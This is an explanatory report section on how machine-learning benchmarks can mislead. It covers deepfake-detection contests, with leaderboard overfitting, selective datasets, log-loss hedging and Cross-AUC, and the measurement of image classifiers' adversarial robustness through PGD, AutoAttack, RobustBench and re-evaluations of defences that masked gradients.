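The method in *The Ladder* limits how much entrants can learn from each posted score. The organiser picks a step size, such as half a percentage point. If a new entry beats the team's previous best by more than that, the leaderboard shows the new score, rounded to the nearest step. Otherwise it keeps showing the old score. The entrant with random answers would see the same number almost every time and could not tell which sets to reverse. Blum and Hardt proved that the posted scores stay close to the true quality of each team's best entry, even if entrants adapt to those scores. They also tested the method on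 real submissions to a Kaggle contest, where it worked well.

An honest team pays for this protection by not seeing improvements smaller than the step, and many real improvements are small. The method also assumes that each entrant has one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that to keep the error below $\epsilon$ when an entrant holds $M$ accounts, the organiser needs a number of test items that grows roughly as

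$$\frac{M}{\epsilon^3}.$$

Ten accounts call for ten times as much test data, and halving the error takes eight times as much.

A hidden final test is simpler and stronger. In the NTIRE 2026 contest for detecting deepfakes in degraded pictures, the 337 participants had only 24 hours to process the unlabelled test set, which left little time to train on it. The organisers then scored the top entries on a private set, according to *Robust Deepfake Detection, NTIRE 2026 Challenge*. The SAFE contest hid its data from the start. Even a private score slightly overstates the winner's ability, because the winner is chosen as the best of many entries. With 10,000 videos, as in Facebook's private test, the best of 1,000 equally good detectors would gain about 1.3 points by chance.

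A hidden test also becomes less useful with each round of published results, because people learn something about which methods suit it. Replacing the videos solves that problem, but then nobody can tell whether a higher score the next year comes from better detectors or easier videos. Organisers can check by running old detectors on the new videos, if they kept working copies. Collecting and labelling new videos also costs money each time.

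### Choosing the datasets

Researchers who develop a detector usually choose which datasets to report. Yermakov and colleagues tested two rival detectors and three versions of their own detector, GenD, on 14 datasets. The table compares the average AUC on all 14 with the average on four of them: UADFV, Google's DFD, Facebook's contest data and the second version of Celeb-DF.

| Detector | Four datasets | All 14 |
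|---|---|---|
| Forensics Adapter | 0.949 | 0.884 |
| GenD, CLIP version | 0.942 | 0.912 |
| GenD, DINO version | 0.932 | 0.916 |
| GenD, PE version | 0.929 | 0.914 |
| Effort | 0.928 | 0.885 |

Forensics Adapter comes first on each of the four datasets and last on the average of all 14. The four are popular choices, so researchers could report only those in good faith and still mislead readers. Someone who wanted a flattering comparison could choose from 1,001 possible sets of four datasets.

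The remedy is a fixed list of datasets that researchers agree on before they have results. It takes more computing, and the list will become outdated. It also needs a maintainer whom the competing groups trust, since Yermakov and colleagues chose these 14 datasets themselves and their own detector ranked first.

### Outside data and a disqualification

A team can also raise its score by finding better training data. *Robust Deepfake Detection* (2026), which describes an entry to the NTIRE contest, reports a validation AUC of 0.745 after training on datasets that each covered a single domain. With a more varied pool of training data, the validation AUC was 0.930, though the AUC on the public test was only 0.871. Better data does improve the detector, but readers may wrongly credit the gain to the model's design because the leaderboard shows only the final score.

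The team All Faces Are Real was disqualified from first place in Facebook's contest in a dispute over outside data, according to Synced (2020) and Analytics India Magazine's *Online Backlash Starts Against Facebook & Kaggle After Disqualifying The Winners*. The rules allowed outside data if every entrant could get it for free. The team had used a public collection of portraits from Flickr and a set of face images it had put together from YouTube videos whose licence permits commercial use.

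Facebook objected that some of this data "clearly appears to infringe third party rights", but the team said it never learned which items Facebook meant. The team denied knowingly breaking any rule. It also asked why Kaggle had never explained that outside data had to meet the stricter rules for documenting a winning entry.

The reports agree on the disqualification and the reason for it, but Meta AI still lists the team in seventh place with a log loss of 0.445, worse than the winner's 0.428. Facebook may have counted a different entry from the team, although the reports don't explain this. The dispute was about permission to use the data, and nobody accused the team of having seen the test videos, so the disqualification gives no reason to think the original score overstated how well the detector worked.

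Organisers could avoid such disputes by making everyone train on the same data. That would isolate the effect of a model's design, but it would also rule out changing the training data, one of the most effective known ways to improve a detector. Separate rankings for fixed and open training data would allow for both, but would split the entrants. At the very least, organisers should settle questions about licences while teams can still change their data.

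### Hedged probabilities

Log loss, the scoring rule in Facebook's contest, allows a detector to improve its score without changing a single verdict. Take a detector that is right about 80% of videos and always claims 99% confidence. Its average penalty is

$$-0.8 \ln 0.99 - 0.2 \ln 0.01 \approx 0.93,$$

which is worse than the 0.69 for answering 0.5 every time. Suppose its developer now replaces every 0.99 with 0.8 and every 0.01 with 0.2. The penalty becomes

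$$-0.8 \ln 0.8 - 0.2 \ln 0.2 \approx 0.50.$$

The detector still gives the same verdicts and ranks the videos in the same order. Its score has improved by almost half because its confidence figures now match how often it is right. That has some value, since a journalist would rather see an accurate 80% than a false 99%.

The best amount of hedging depends on how hard the test is, which entrants have to guess in advance. A team that expects a difficult private test can move all its probabilities towards 0.5 and beat a team that has a better detector but expected an easy one. Reporting AUC next to log loss would expose this, because AUC depends only on the order of the scores.

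### Scores that shift between datasets

AUC has the opposite weakness. *A Sanity Check for Multi-In-Domain Face Forgery Detection in the Real World* (2025) gives the example of a detector that scores every fake at 0.9 and every real item at 0.8. Its AUC is a perfect 1, yet with a threshold of 0.5 it would label everything fake. A threshold of 0.85 would fix that, but only if real items from other sources also scored below 0.85.

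*Beyond Frame-Level Accuracy* (2026) describes a detector that kept a moderate AUC on an unfamiliar dataset while its accuracy at the old threshold dropped severely. Averaging AUCs from several datasets hides this kind of failure because each AUC compares real and fake items only within one dataset.

Luo, Chen and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking Cross-Domain Evaluation for Face Forgery Detection*, propose a score that compares them across datasets. With $K$ datasets, let $R_i$ be the real items in dataset $i$ and $F_j$ the fakes in dataset $j$. Then

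$$\text{Cross-AUC} = \frac{1}{K(K-1)} \sum_{i \neq j} \text{AUC}(R_i, F_j).$$

Suppose a detector scores real items 0.1 and fakes 0.3 in one dataset, and real items 0.6 and fakes 0.8 in another. Its AUC is 1 on each dataset. Comparing real items from the first dataset with fakes from the second also gives an AUC of 1. But comparing real items from the second with fakes from the first gives an AUC of 0, because the real items score higher. The Cross-AUC is the average of these two cross-dataset results, 0.5. No single threshold would work for both datasets.

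Luo and colleagues tested ten detectors, including their own, on five datasets, which make 20 such pairings.

| Detector | Average ordinary AUC | Cross-AUC | Worst pairing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forensics Adapter | 0.905 | 0.881 | 0.665 |
| Luo and colleagues' detector | 0.886 | 0.885 | 0.747 |
| Effort | 0.853 | 0.850 | 0.731 |
| Xception | 0.775 | 0.774 | 0.623 |

The paper reporting these Cross-AUC results calls the drops substantial, but the averages hardly change. A shift in scores that makes one pairing harder usually makes the reverse pairing easier. Forensics Adapter, for example, scored 0.980 in one direction and 0.665 in the other when the first version of Celeb-DF was paired with a preview of Facebook's contest data. The worst pairing is therefore more informative than the average. By that measure, the detector with the best ordinary AUC falls behind two others in the table.

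In a similar check for speech, *Why Speech Deepfake Detectors Won’t Generalize* (2025) pairs each generator's output with several sets of real recordings, because a single pooled test made up mostly of clean, read speech can make a detector look better than it is.

The drawback of Cross-AUC is that it doesn't use matched videos. The real and fake videos in each pairing differ in camera, lighting and compression, so a detector that relies on these differences may score higher on one pairing and lower on another for reasons unrelated to forgery. Cross-AUC makes sense as an addition to ordinary AUC on matched data, but not as a replacement.

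*When AUC Misleads* (Nguyen, Radoi and colleagues, 2026) uses the name Cross-AUC for a different measure, which combines the average of the ordinary AUCs with the distance between the scores of real and fake items. Results on the two measures are not comparable, so readers also need to check which one a paper uses.

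## How is resistance to adversarial examples measured?

A classifier combines thousands of pixel values, so an attacker can change its answer without visibly changing the picture by slightly adjusting all of them at once, each in the direction that favors a wrong answer. To measure resistance, a benchmark has to search for the most harmful combination of adjustments. A poor search makes a weak classifier look strong, so the quality of the search matters as much as the choice of pictures.

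### Why tiny changes add up

Researchers often measure resistance on CIFAR-10, a dataset of photographs of ten kinds of thing, such as ships, frogs and horses. Each photograph is 32 by 32 pixels, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so a photograph is a list of 3,072 numbers, here scaled from 0 to 1.

Take a very simple classifier that multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and answers "ship" if the total is above zero. Suppose every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. An attacker who may change each value by 8/255 lowers the values with positive weights and raises the others. Each change moves the score by only about 0.0003, but they all push it the same way:

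$$3072 \times 0.01 \times \frac{8}{255} \approx 0.96.$$

A ship image that scored 0.9 now scores below zero. Random noise of the same size typically moves the score by only about 0.017, because the pushes mostly cancel out and their total grows with the square root of the number of input values, 3,072. A classifier can therefore handle grainy photographs well and still fail under attack. Neural networks often behave roughly like this over small distances, even though they are not linear.

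### The worst case and its upper bound

Robust accuracy is a worst case over all the allowed changes. For a classifier $f$ and $N$ test pictures $x_i$ with correct labels $y_i$, it is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\;\min_{\|d\| \leq \varepsilon}\left[f(x_i + d) = y_i\right],$$

where the bracket is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The minimum is 1 only if the classifier is right for every allowed change $d$, so a single harmful change loses the picture.

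The worst change is easy to work out for the linear classifier, but nobody can try every possibility for a neural network. If each value can move by up to eight whole steps in either direction, one CIFAR-10 picture has as many as $17^{3072}$ versions, a number with 3,780 digits. Croce and colleagues note that finding the worst one is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case.

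An attack tries only a few of these versions. If it finds one that the classifier gets wrong, the classifier is not robust on that picture. If it finds none, one may still exist among the versions it didn't try. The share of pictures that the classifier still gets right under attack is therefore an upper bound on its true robust accuracy.

### Projected gradient descent

The usual way to search is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the basis of a defence as well. The attack tries to raise the loss $L$, a number that grows as the classifier gives less probability to the correct label. It works as follows:

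1. Start with a small random change within the limit.
2. Calculate the gradient, which shows for each pixel value whether raising it would increase or reduce the loss.
3. Move every value by a fixed step $\alpha$ in the direction that increases the loss.
4. Pull back any value that is now more than $\varepsilon$ from the original, then return to the second step.

In symbols, each round computes

$$d_t = \operatorname{proj}\left(d_{t-1} + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\left(\nabla_d L(f(x + d_{t-1}), y)\right)\right),$$

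where "proj" (projection) is the pulling back. Suppose a pixel value starts at 100 on the scale from 0 to 255, with a limit of 8 and a step of 2. The random start puts it at 103. If the gradient favours raising it each time, it goes to 105, then 107, then 109, which the projection cuts to 108.

PGD follows the local gradient of the classifier's loss, so it can stop at a local maximum and miss a higher one. Starting from a different random point may give a better result. The result also depends on the number and size of the steps, and an attack with poor settings can make a weak classifier look robust.

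### Adversarial training

The defence that Madry and colleagues built on this attack is called adversarial training. For each batch of training pictures, PGD first looks for harmful changes to the current network. The training procedure then adjusts the network to give the correct labels to the altered pictures. The next batch faces an attack on the adjusted network, so the training examples change as the network does. The goal is to find the internal numbers $\theta$ that minimise the average worst-case loss:

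$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|d\| \leq \varepsilon} L(f_\theta(x + d), y)\right].$$

Changing the network also changes which altered picture is worst, so training on the current worst case might not reduce the worst-case loss. Madry and colleagues cite Danskin's theorem from optimisation theory, which implies that, for smooth functions, an adjustment that reduces the loss on the current worst-case picture also reduces the worst-case loss. PGD only approximates the worst case, so the theorem doesn't guarantee success, but in their experiments the loss under attack fell consistently during training.

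The main drawback of adversarial training is the amount of computation it needs. Researchers commonly use ten PGD steps for each training picture, which multiplies the computation in each round of training by about nine, according to *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024).

### AutoAttack

PGD leaves a researcher to choose the step size and the loss, and a choice that suits one defence may fail on another. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, removed these choices. Their AutoAttack combines four attacks and uses the same settings for every model:

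- APGD-CE is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size and uses cross-entropy, the ordinary training loss.
- APGD-DLR does the same with a loss based on the gap between the correct class and its strongest rival. This loss stays the same if someone multiplies all the classifier's outputs by a constant, which can make cross-entropy useless as a guide.
- FAB looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong answer.
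- Square Attack is a black-box attack that makes random changes and keeps the ones that help.

A picture counts as misclassified if any of the four attacks succeeds on it. Suppose a classifier labels 90 of 100 pictures correctly before any attack. Attack A causes errors on 20 of those 90 and attack B on 25, with 15 in common. Together they cause errors on 20 + 25 − 15 = 30, so robust accuracy is 60%. Attack A alone would have given 70% and attack B alone 65%. Averaging the two, as the 2017 contest at NIPS did with its attacks, would have given 67.5%.

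Croce and Hein give two reasons for combining different attacks. Some classifiers resist one attack almost completely but are fooled by another. Also, two attacks with the same success rate may succeed on different pictures.

Croce and colleagues give a small example using 50 CIFAR-10 pictures, of which a classifier labelled 46 correctly. Ordinary PGD reduced this number to 29, while APGD-CE reduced it to 27. APGD-DLR then caused one more to be misclassified, leaving 26 correct, a robust accuracy of 52%. The gain over ordinary PGD is modest here because the classifier was adversarially trained. AutoAttack makes a much larger difference for defences that merely interfere with PGD.

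There is some evidence that the upper bound is close to the true value for adversarially trained models. Madry and colleagues ran a leaderboard of attacks on their CIFAR-10 classifier, and Croce and colleagues report that the results of the best two attacks differed by only 0.03 percentage points. However, attacks built on similar ideas could miss the same weakness.

### RobustBench

RobustBench, a leaderboard run by Croce and colleagues, uses AutoAttack to compare other researchers' models. It covers CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (pictures the same size as CIFAR-10's, in 100 classes) and ImageNet (larger photographs, in 1,000 classes). The attacker may change each pixel value by up to 8/255 on the CIFAR datasets and up to 4/255 on ImageNet.

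Another CIFAR-10 ranking limits the overall size of the change, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes, to 0.5. The attacker could change one value by half its range, or all 3,072 values by about 2/255 each. RobustBench also ranks models on ordinary damage such as fog and noise, which isn't meant to cause errors.

The organisers restrict which models may enter so that a standard attack has a fair chance of working. A model's gradients must generally be non-zero. A classifier that rounds pixel values to a few levels, for instance, gives PGD no gradient to follow. Models must also give the same answer every time for the same picture, because randomness makes gradients noisy and the score unstable. A model may not run an optimisation procedure during classification, since gradients then require a great deal of computation or are difficult to calculate.

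Croce and colleagues argue that defences that break these rules usually make harmful changes harder to find without making them rarer. They admit that the rules may bias the leaderboard, since a good defence that breaks them would be left out, but they preferred a reliable ranking to one open to every defence.

Each entry also needs a public paper, and its developers must share the trained model, at least with the organisers, who repeat the test. RobustBench can temporarily list a model without this check, but marks the result as unverified.

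A warning flag marks results where AutoAttack may have overstated a model's robustness. It appears when Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient-based attacks have finished. Square Attack uses less information about the model than those attacks do, so if it does noticeably better, the gradients are probably misleading. One flagged defence had a robust accuracy of 52.4% in its original paper and 18.5% under AutoAttack. Croce and colleagues then ran Square Attack from 30 random starts instead of one, and robust accuracy fell to 7.4%.

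The organisers also accept results from outside attacks, including adaptive attacks designed for a particular defence, and rank each model by the lowest score found. MeanSparse, which adds a step to the leading model to suppress small variations in its internal values, scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, the highest figure on the CIFAR-10 list. According to RobustBench, a version of APGD adapted to the extra step cut this to 73.10%, which puts MeanSparse in second place. Bunzel (2026) still calls MeanSparse the most robust CIFAR-10 model because *VanillaBench*, a comparison of the leaderboard's models with undefended ones, uses the AutoAttack figure.

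### Scores in 2026

A normally trained network correctly labels 94.78% of unaltered pictures on CIFAR-10 and 76.52% on ImageNet, but 0% on both under attack. The table compares the earliest defence on each list with its leader in 2026.

| Pictures | Limit on the change | Earliest defence | Leader | Leader on unaltered pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per value | 44.04% (2017) | 73.71% | 93.68% |
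| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 overall | 66.44% (2019) | 84.97% | 95.54% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 per value | 28.42% (2019) | 42.66% | 75.22% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 per value | 29.22% (2019) | 59.68% | 78.62% |

The best score on the main CIFAR-10 list rose by more than 22 points between 2017 and March 2021, to 66.56%, but by only 7 points after that. The current leader, from Bartoldson and colleagues, dates from 2024, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranks it first. None of the 186 defended models that Bunzel counted across the four lists was published after 2024.

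The top model on ImageNet comes from *MIMIR* (2023), which pre-trains a network on partly hidden pictures before adversarial training. It leads the next model by 0.12 percentage points, or six of the 5,000 test pictures, which is far too few to show that one method is better.

*Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports the best published ImageNet result, 71.0% under AutoAttack with the same limit and the usual 5,000 pictures. That is about 11 points above the listed leader, but the result isn't on the leaderboard. The leaderboard has therefore moved slowly partly because researchers have stopped updating it, and a reader who relied on it would underestimate what adversarial training can do.

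### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Robust models make more mistakes on unaltered pictures than undefended models do. Bunzel compared each robust model with an undefended one of the same or a similar design. On average, the robust models' accuracy was lower by 7.6 points on the main CIFAR-10 list, 17.5 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. The ImageNet figure is the most dependable because every model there had an exact match. Bunzel had to use a similar design for about half of all the models. On CIFAR-100, the average loss is 14 points when only exact matches are counted.

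Whether the loss is worth accepting depends on how often attacks happen. The best undefended CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's comparison labels 99.5% of pictures correctly. Assume it gets every attacked picture wrong, and let $q$ be the share of pictures that someone has attacked. The leading robust model makes fewer mistakes overall when

$$0.9368(1-q) + 0.7371q > 0.995(1-q),$$

which holds when $q$ is above about 7%. With the listed ImageNet leader and the best undefended model, at 91%, the share has to exceed about 17%. Few ordinary services face attacks that often. The calculation treats all mistakes alike, though, and a robust model may be worth having at a much lower rate of attack if a deliberate error does far more harm than an accidental one.

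### More computing and more pictures

The recent gains have come largely from more training data and computing. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training pictures, so researchers use generative models to make more. Bartoldson and colleagues trained their best model on 300 million synthetic pictures. They also found that earlier researchers had used models too large for the amount of data. With the same amount of computing as the previous record holder, a network less than a third of the size scored almost a point higher.

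To predict how far this approach can go, they trained networks with between 6 million and 316 million internal numbers on up to 100 million pictures. They then fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts the loss from the size of the model and dataset. With perfect synthetic pictures it becomes

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E,$$

where $N$ is the size of the network, $D$ is the number of training pictures, and the other letters are constants estimated from the experiments. The first two terms shrink as the network and dataset grow, but $E$ remains however much anyone spends. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that accuracy under attack would level off near 90%. Getting there would take roughly $10^{30}$ calculations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end graphics processors. Their record model used a little over $10^{21}$, so the estimate extends the formula to almost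 a billion times as much computing. The exact figures deserve little trust, but the formula predicted the results of their new training runs well, and it makes a rapid rise through size alone unlikely.

Wang and colleagues had more success on ImageNet, where they could use real pictures from the web. They reduced computation by training mostly on small pictures with a one-step attack, then finishing with full-size pictures and a three-step attack. The table shows robust accuracy under 20 steps of PGD, which gives somewhat higher scores than AutoAttack.

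| Network | Largest training dataset | Computing, relative to the first row | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 1.3 million pictures | 1 | 52.5% |
| ViT-L | 1.3 million | 3 | 54.7% |
| ViT-H | 1.3 million | 11 | 54.9% |
| ViT-H | 13 million | 16 | 60.5% |
| ViT-H | 1.3 billion | 77 | 68.2% |

On the smallest dataset, moving from ViT-L to ViT-H more than tripled the computing and gained only 0.2 points. The same network gained far more from additional pictures. An even larger network produced the 71.0% result, using about 12 times the computing of the previous best ImageNet model. It also labelled 83.9% of unaltered pictures correctly, more than any robust model on the leaderboard, so ordinary accuracy and robustness can improve together with enough data.

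The computation needed for adversarial training may also grow more slowly than model size. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) measured how much adversarial training language models needed before an attack on their spam classification succeeded no more than 10% of the time. The computation required grew as the 0.6th power of model size, so a model ten times as large needed about four times as much. As a share of the computation used for the original training, it fell from about 0.3% for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest. Training against a weaker attack did not reach the 10% target at any model size. These results may not apply to images, because the models classified text and had a much easier goal than the ImageNet or CIFAR-10 tests set.

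### Attacked pictures that people also misread

The limit on $d$ is supposed to guarantee that a person would still give the original label. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this on the 2,629 CIFAR-10 pictures that their best model got wrong before or after AutoAttack altered them. Three team members labelled the altered pictures and rated their confidence as high or low, and OpenAI's GPT-4 also labelled the pictures.

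On average, the human judges were right about 64% of the time, and they did about 25% better on the unaltered versions. Bartoldson and colleagues counted a picture as valid if at least two of its four judges gave the correct label, or if one did so with high confidence. That left 727 invalid pictures. Some of these no longer showed anything clear, but for 39% of the invalid pictures, most of the judges made the same mistake as the network. The attack had altered one picture of a horse so much that people no longer recognised the animal as a horse.

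If we assume people would classify all the other pictures correctly, their accuracy on the full test would be 90.46%, close to the limit the scaling law predicts. Bartoldson and colleagues take this match as support for both estimates, but the support is weak because the judges were three researchers from the team and the scaling-law figure comes from a very long extrapolation. People also misread some of the unaltered pictures, which are tiny and blurred, so the attack didn't cause all of their errors.

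Still, the finding means that a classifier with a perfect score, one that gave every altered picture its original label, would disagree with people about what some of the pictures show. Bartoldson and colleagues propose removing the 727 pictures, which raises their model's score from 73.71% to 79.49%. But they looked for invalid pictures only among the model's mistakes, so the correction could only raise its score. A fair correction would require checking all 10,000 pictures for each model, because AutoAttack alters them differently each time.

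### Certified defences

A certified defence comes with a proof that no allowed change can alter the classifier's answer on a given picture. Robust accuracy is at least the share of pictures that the classifier labels correctly and that have such a proof, and at most the share that it still labels correctly under an attack.

The proof is simple for the linear classifier because no allowed change can move its score by more than 0.96. A picture of a ship that scores 1.2 is therefore safe from every attack within the limit. For a neural network, one method calculates the range of values that each number in the first layer could take under any allowed change, uses those ranges to calculate the ranges in the next layer, and continues to the output. If the lowest possible score for the correct class is above the highest possible score for every other class, the picture is safe.

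These ranges quickly become too wide. Suppose two numbers inside the network always equal each other and lie between 1 and 3. Their difference is always 0, but a calculation that uses only the two ranges gives a range from −2 to 2. These errors build up from layer to layer, so the method may fail to certify a picture that is safe. Croce and colleagues leave lower bounds out of their ranking because they often greatly underestimate robustness, especially for networks that weren't trained for certification.

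One certified CIFAR-10 entry has a proven robust accuracy of at least 32.24%, and it scored 32.64% against AutoAttack. Its true robust accuracy must therefore lie between those figures, and no future attack within the limit can push it below 32.24%. The leading model's 73.71% has no such guarantee, although years of attacks on adversarially trained models make a large drop unlikely.

The certainty is expensive. The certified network labels only 44.73% of unaltered pictures correctly, less than the leading model manages under attack.

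## Why do defences that score well fail when attacked again?

An attack gives an upper bound on a defence's robust accuracy, so a better attack can only lower the figure. When outside researchers attacked published defences again, the figure usually fell a long way, often to zero. In most cases, the first attack had failed to find harmful changes that were within the allowed limit.

### Gradient masking

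A defence masks its gradients if they no longer point towards a change to the picture that would fool the model. PGD and similar attacks follow those gradients, so they fail to find such a change, and the picture looks safe although it isn't.

The linear classifier answers "ship" when its total is above zero. Changes of up to 8/255 per value can lower the total by 0.96, enough to make the classifier miss a ship that scores 0.9. If the developer makes the classifier output only 1 for "ship" and 0 for everything else, a tiny change to the picture almost never alters the output. The gradient is then zero nearly everywhere, so PGD, which follows the gradient, fails. The classifier now seems almost as accurate under attack as on unaltered pictures. But the same harmful change still works, and an attacker who reads the code can find it by working with the total instead of the output.

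Athalye and colleagues use the term "obfuscated gradients" for gradient masking that results from a defence's design. They trace it to three causes, any of which a developer can introduce unintentionally: steps with no usable gradient, randomness, and chains of calculations so long that the gradient shrinks to almost nothing or becomes enormous.

Evaluators look for results that should not occur if the attack is working properly. Athalye and colleagues list five:

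- An attack that takes a single step does better than one that takes many.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box attack, which has more information.
- Some pictures survive even when the attacker may change them without limit.
- A much larger limit doesn't make the attack succeed more often.
- Random changes cause errors on pictures where the gradient-based attack found none.

Thermometer encoding turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros. Its developers combined it with adversarial training and measured 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under white-box attack. Accuracy fell to 67% under a black-box attack, which used images made to fool a different model, and to 30% under an attack by Athalye and colleagues. Adversarial training without the encoding kept about 50%. The encoding had weakened the attack used in training, so the network never learned to resist stronger ones.

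Researchers soon began to treat the absence of these five signs as proof that a defence was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, object that the signs don't cover every kind of masking. The list can show that an evaluation is unreliable, but an unreliable evaluation can still pass it.

### Re-evaluations from 2017 to 2020

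In 2017, several teams had given up on classifying adversarial examples correctly and were trying to detect and reject them instead. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) evaded all ten detectors proposed in the first seven papers on this approach. Against an attacker who knew the method, five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets. One detector caught 98.5% of altered handwritten digits when the attacker didn't know about it, but an attacker who did know succeeded every time, with changes only about 10% larger than those needed to fool an undefended classifier.

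Athalye and colleagues examined all nine papers at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven of the nine defences relied on masked gradients. The table shows how much accuracy each defence kept under attack.

| Defence | Pictures | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Compressing or rebuilding the picture | ImageNet | 0% |
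| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 0% |
| Randomly switching off parts of the network | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Flagging pictures with unusual neighbours | CIFAR-10 | 5% |
| PixelDefend (cleaning with a generative model) | CIFAR-10 | 9% |
| Defense-GAN (rebuilding with a generative model) | Handwritten digits | 55% |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 15% |

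The limits on the change differ between rows, so the rows do not form a ranking. Defense-GAN's 55% comes from handwritten digits, a much easier task than the others. Only the two versions of adversarial training had original claims that held up, although the claim for the cascade version was just 16%, with a limit half the usual size.

Developers responded by testing their own defences with adaptive attacks. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share who did so rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues attacked thirteen defences, each based on a different idea, from three leading conferences and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one. Most ended up no more robust than a baseline model.

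The developers had often tested their defences with an attack that beat an earlier defence, without adapting it to their own. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, and their attacks on the thirteen defences were simpler than the ones the developers had tried. One of the thirteen was k-Winners-Take-All, which keeps only the largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero, so that tiny changes to a picture make the output jump. Its score on RobustBench fell from 52.4% to 7.4%. Its developers had masked the gradients on purpose, but the developers of other defences argued at length that their results did not depend on masking. Carlini, in *Are Adversarial Example Defenses Improving?*, concluded that the results depended on masking in every case.

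None of these samples was random, but the 2018 sample included every defence of its type at the conference, and Tramèr and colleagues reported on every defence they had initially selected, so neither team simply picked easy targets. Later studies brought the number of peer-reviewed defences that failed to over thirty. The literature contains thousands of papers, and nobody has re-tested most of them, but there is little reason to expect the other defences to do better.

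### "Ensemble everything everywhere"

A more recent defence, presented in *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024), initially scored high enough to lead RobustBench. It gave a network several copies of each picture at different resolutions, with random noise added. It also used predictions from the network's intermediate layers, because an attack that changes the final answer from "dog" to "car" often leaves those layers still predicting "dog". A rule called CrossMax combined the predictions so that no single overconfident layer could determine the result.

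Under AutoAttack, the defence scored about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 without adversarial training. Adversarial training raised the scores to 78% and 51%, both higher than any on the leaderboard today. The gradients also looked meaningful. When Fort and Lakshminarayanan used them to alter a picture towards a chosen class, the result often resembled that class, which had previously been typical of robust models.

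Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (*Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, 2024) trained the defence with its published code because the strongest versions were not public. They found that CrossMax and the random noise masked the gradients, and designed attacks that accounted for both.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
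| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Best adaptive attacks | 10.9% | 13.6% |

These figures come from only 100 pictures, so the last row could easily be off by several points, but not by enough to support the original claim. A simple check would have shown that the original attack can miss adversarial examples. When Zhang and colleagues modified the classifier so that every test picture had an adversarial example nearby, the attack found only 60% of them.

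The first version of the re-evaluation also contained a mistake, so the near-zero accuracy it reported was wrong. Each round of the attack started from the picture altered in the previous round and measured the limit from there. The changes could therefore grow from 8/255 to 16/255 and eventually to 160/255, which overwhelms the picture. In *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, Fort (2025) explains how he found the error, which the re-evaluation team acknowledged and corrected.

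Using the correct limit, Fort measured a preliminary accuracy of just over 20% on CIFAR-100 for a stronger version of the defence. The two sides therefore still disagree about how much robustness remains, but even Fort's figure is less than half of the original 48%. Zhang and colleagues now save the altered pictures and check them with a separate program, which would have caught the mistake.

### Standard attacks and custom attacks

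Zhang's team included Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein, who created AutoAttack, and Carlini and Tramèr, who argue that each defence needs to be tested with attacks designed for it. They agreed about this defence, but RobustBench's general method for testing defences differs from the one its critics recommend.

Croce and colleagues created RobustBench to find out which of more than 3,000 papers contained ideas that worked, which is impossible if every paper uses a different test. They accept that adaptive attacks are useful, but point out that these take a lot of time and "cannot be standardized by definition". An earlier site, RobustML, collected developers' claims and relied on volunteers to test them, but they found that too few volunteers did. RobustBench instead runs one automatic attack on every model, and admits only models on which that attack should work.

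Tramèr and colleagues argue that no single strategy would have beaten all thirteen defences they studied. An adaptive attack requires someone to work out why a particular defence seems to succeed, and in 2020 they thought nobody could automate this. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that developers can also keep adjusting a defence until a fixed attack such as AutoAttack fails, whether or not the defence has become more robust.

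The size of the error depends heavily on the kind of defence. Custom attacks lowered the score of the adversarially trained MeanSparse by only about 2 points, but that of "Ensemble everything everywhere" by 51. RobustBench's rules would have kept the second defence off the leaderboard because of its randomness. The organisers are right that a standard attack can compare hundreds of similar models fairly, which custom attacks can't do because their strength depends on their designers' skill and patience.

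The critics are right about new kinds of defence. A high AutoAttack score is very weak evidence of robustness for a classifier that breaks the rules, and a leaderboard that excludes such classifiers can't show whether one of them works. The rules are also imperfect, since k-Winners-Take-All got onto the list. RobustBench ranks models by the lowest accuracy found, which largely settles the dispute in principle. In practice, a model that no expert has attacked can keep a score that is too high.

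A failed custom attack is also hard to interpret. If the defence's developer designed the attack, it may have failed only because the developer stopped improving it too early.

### AI agents as evaluators

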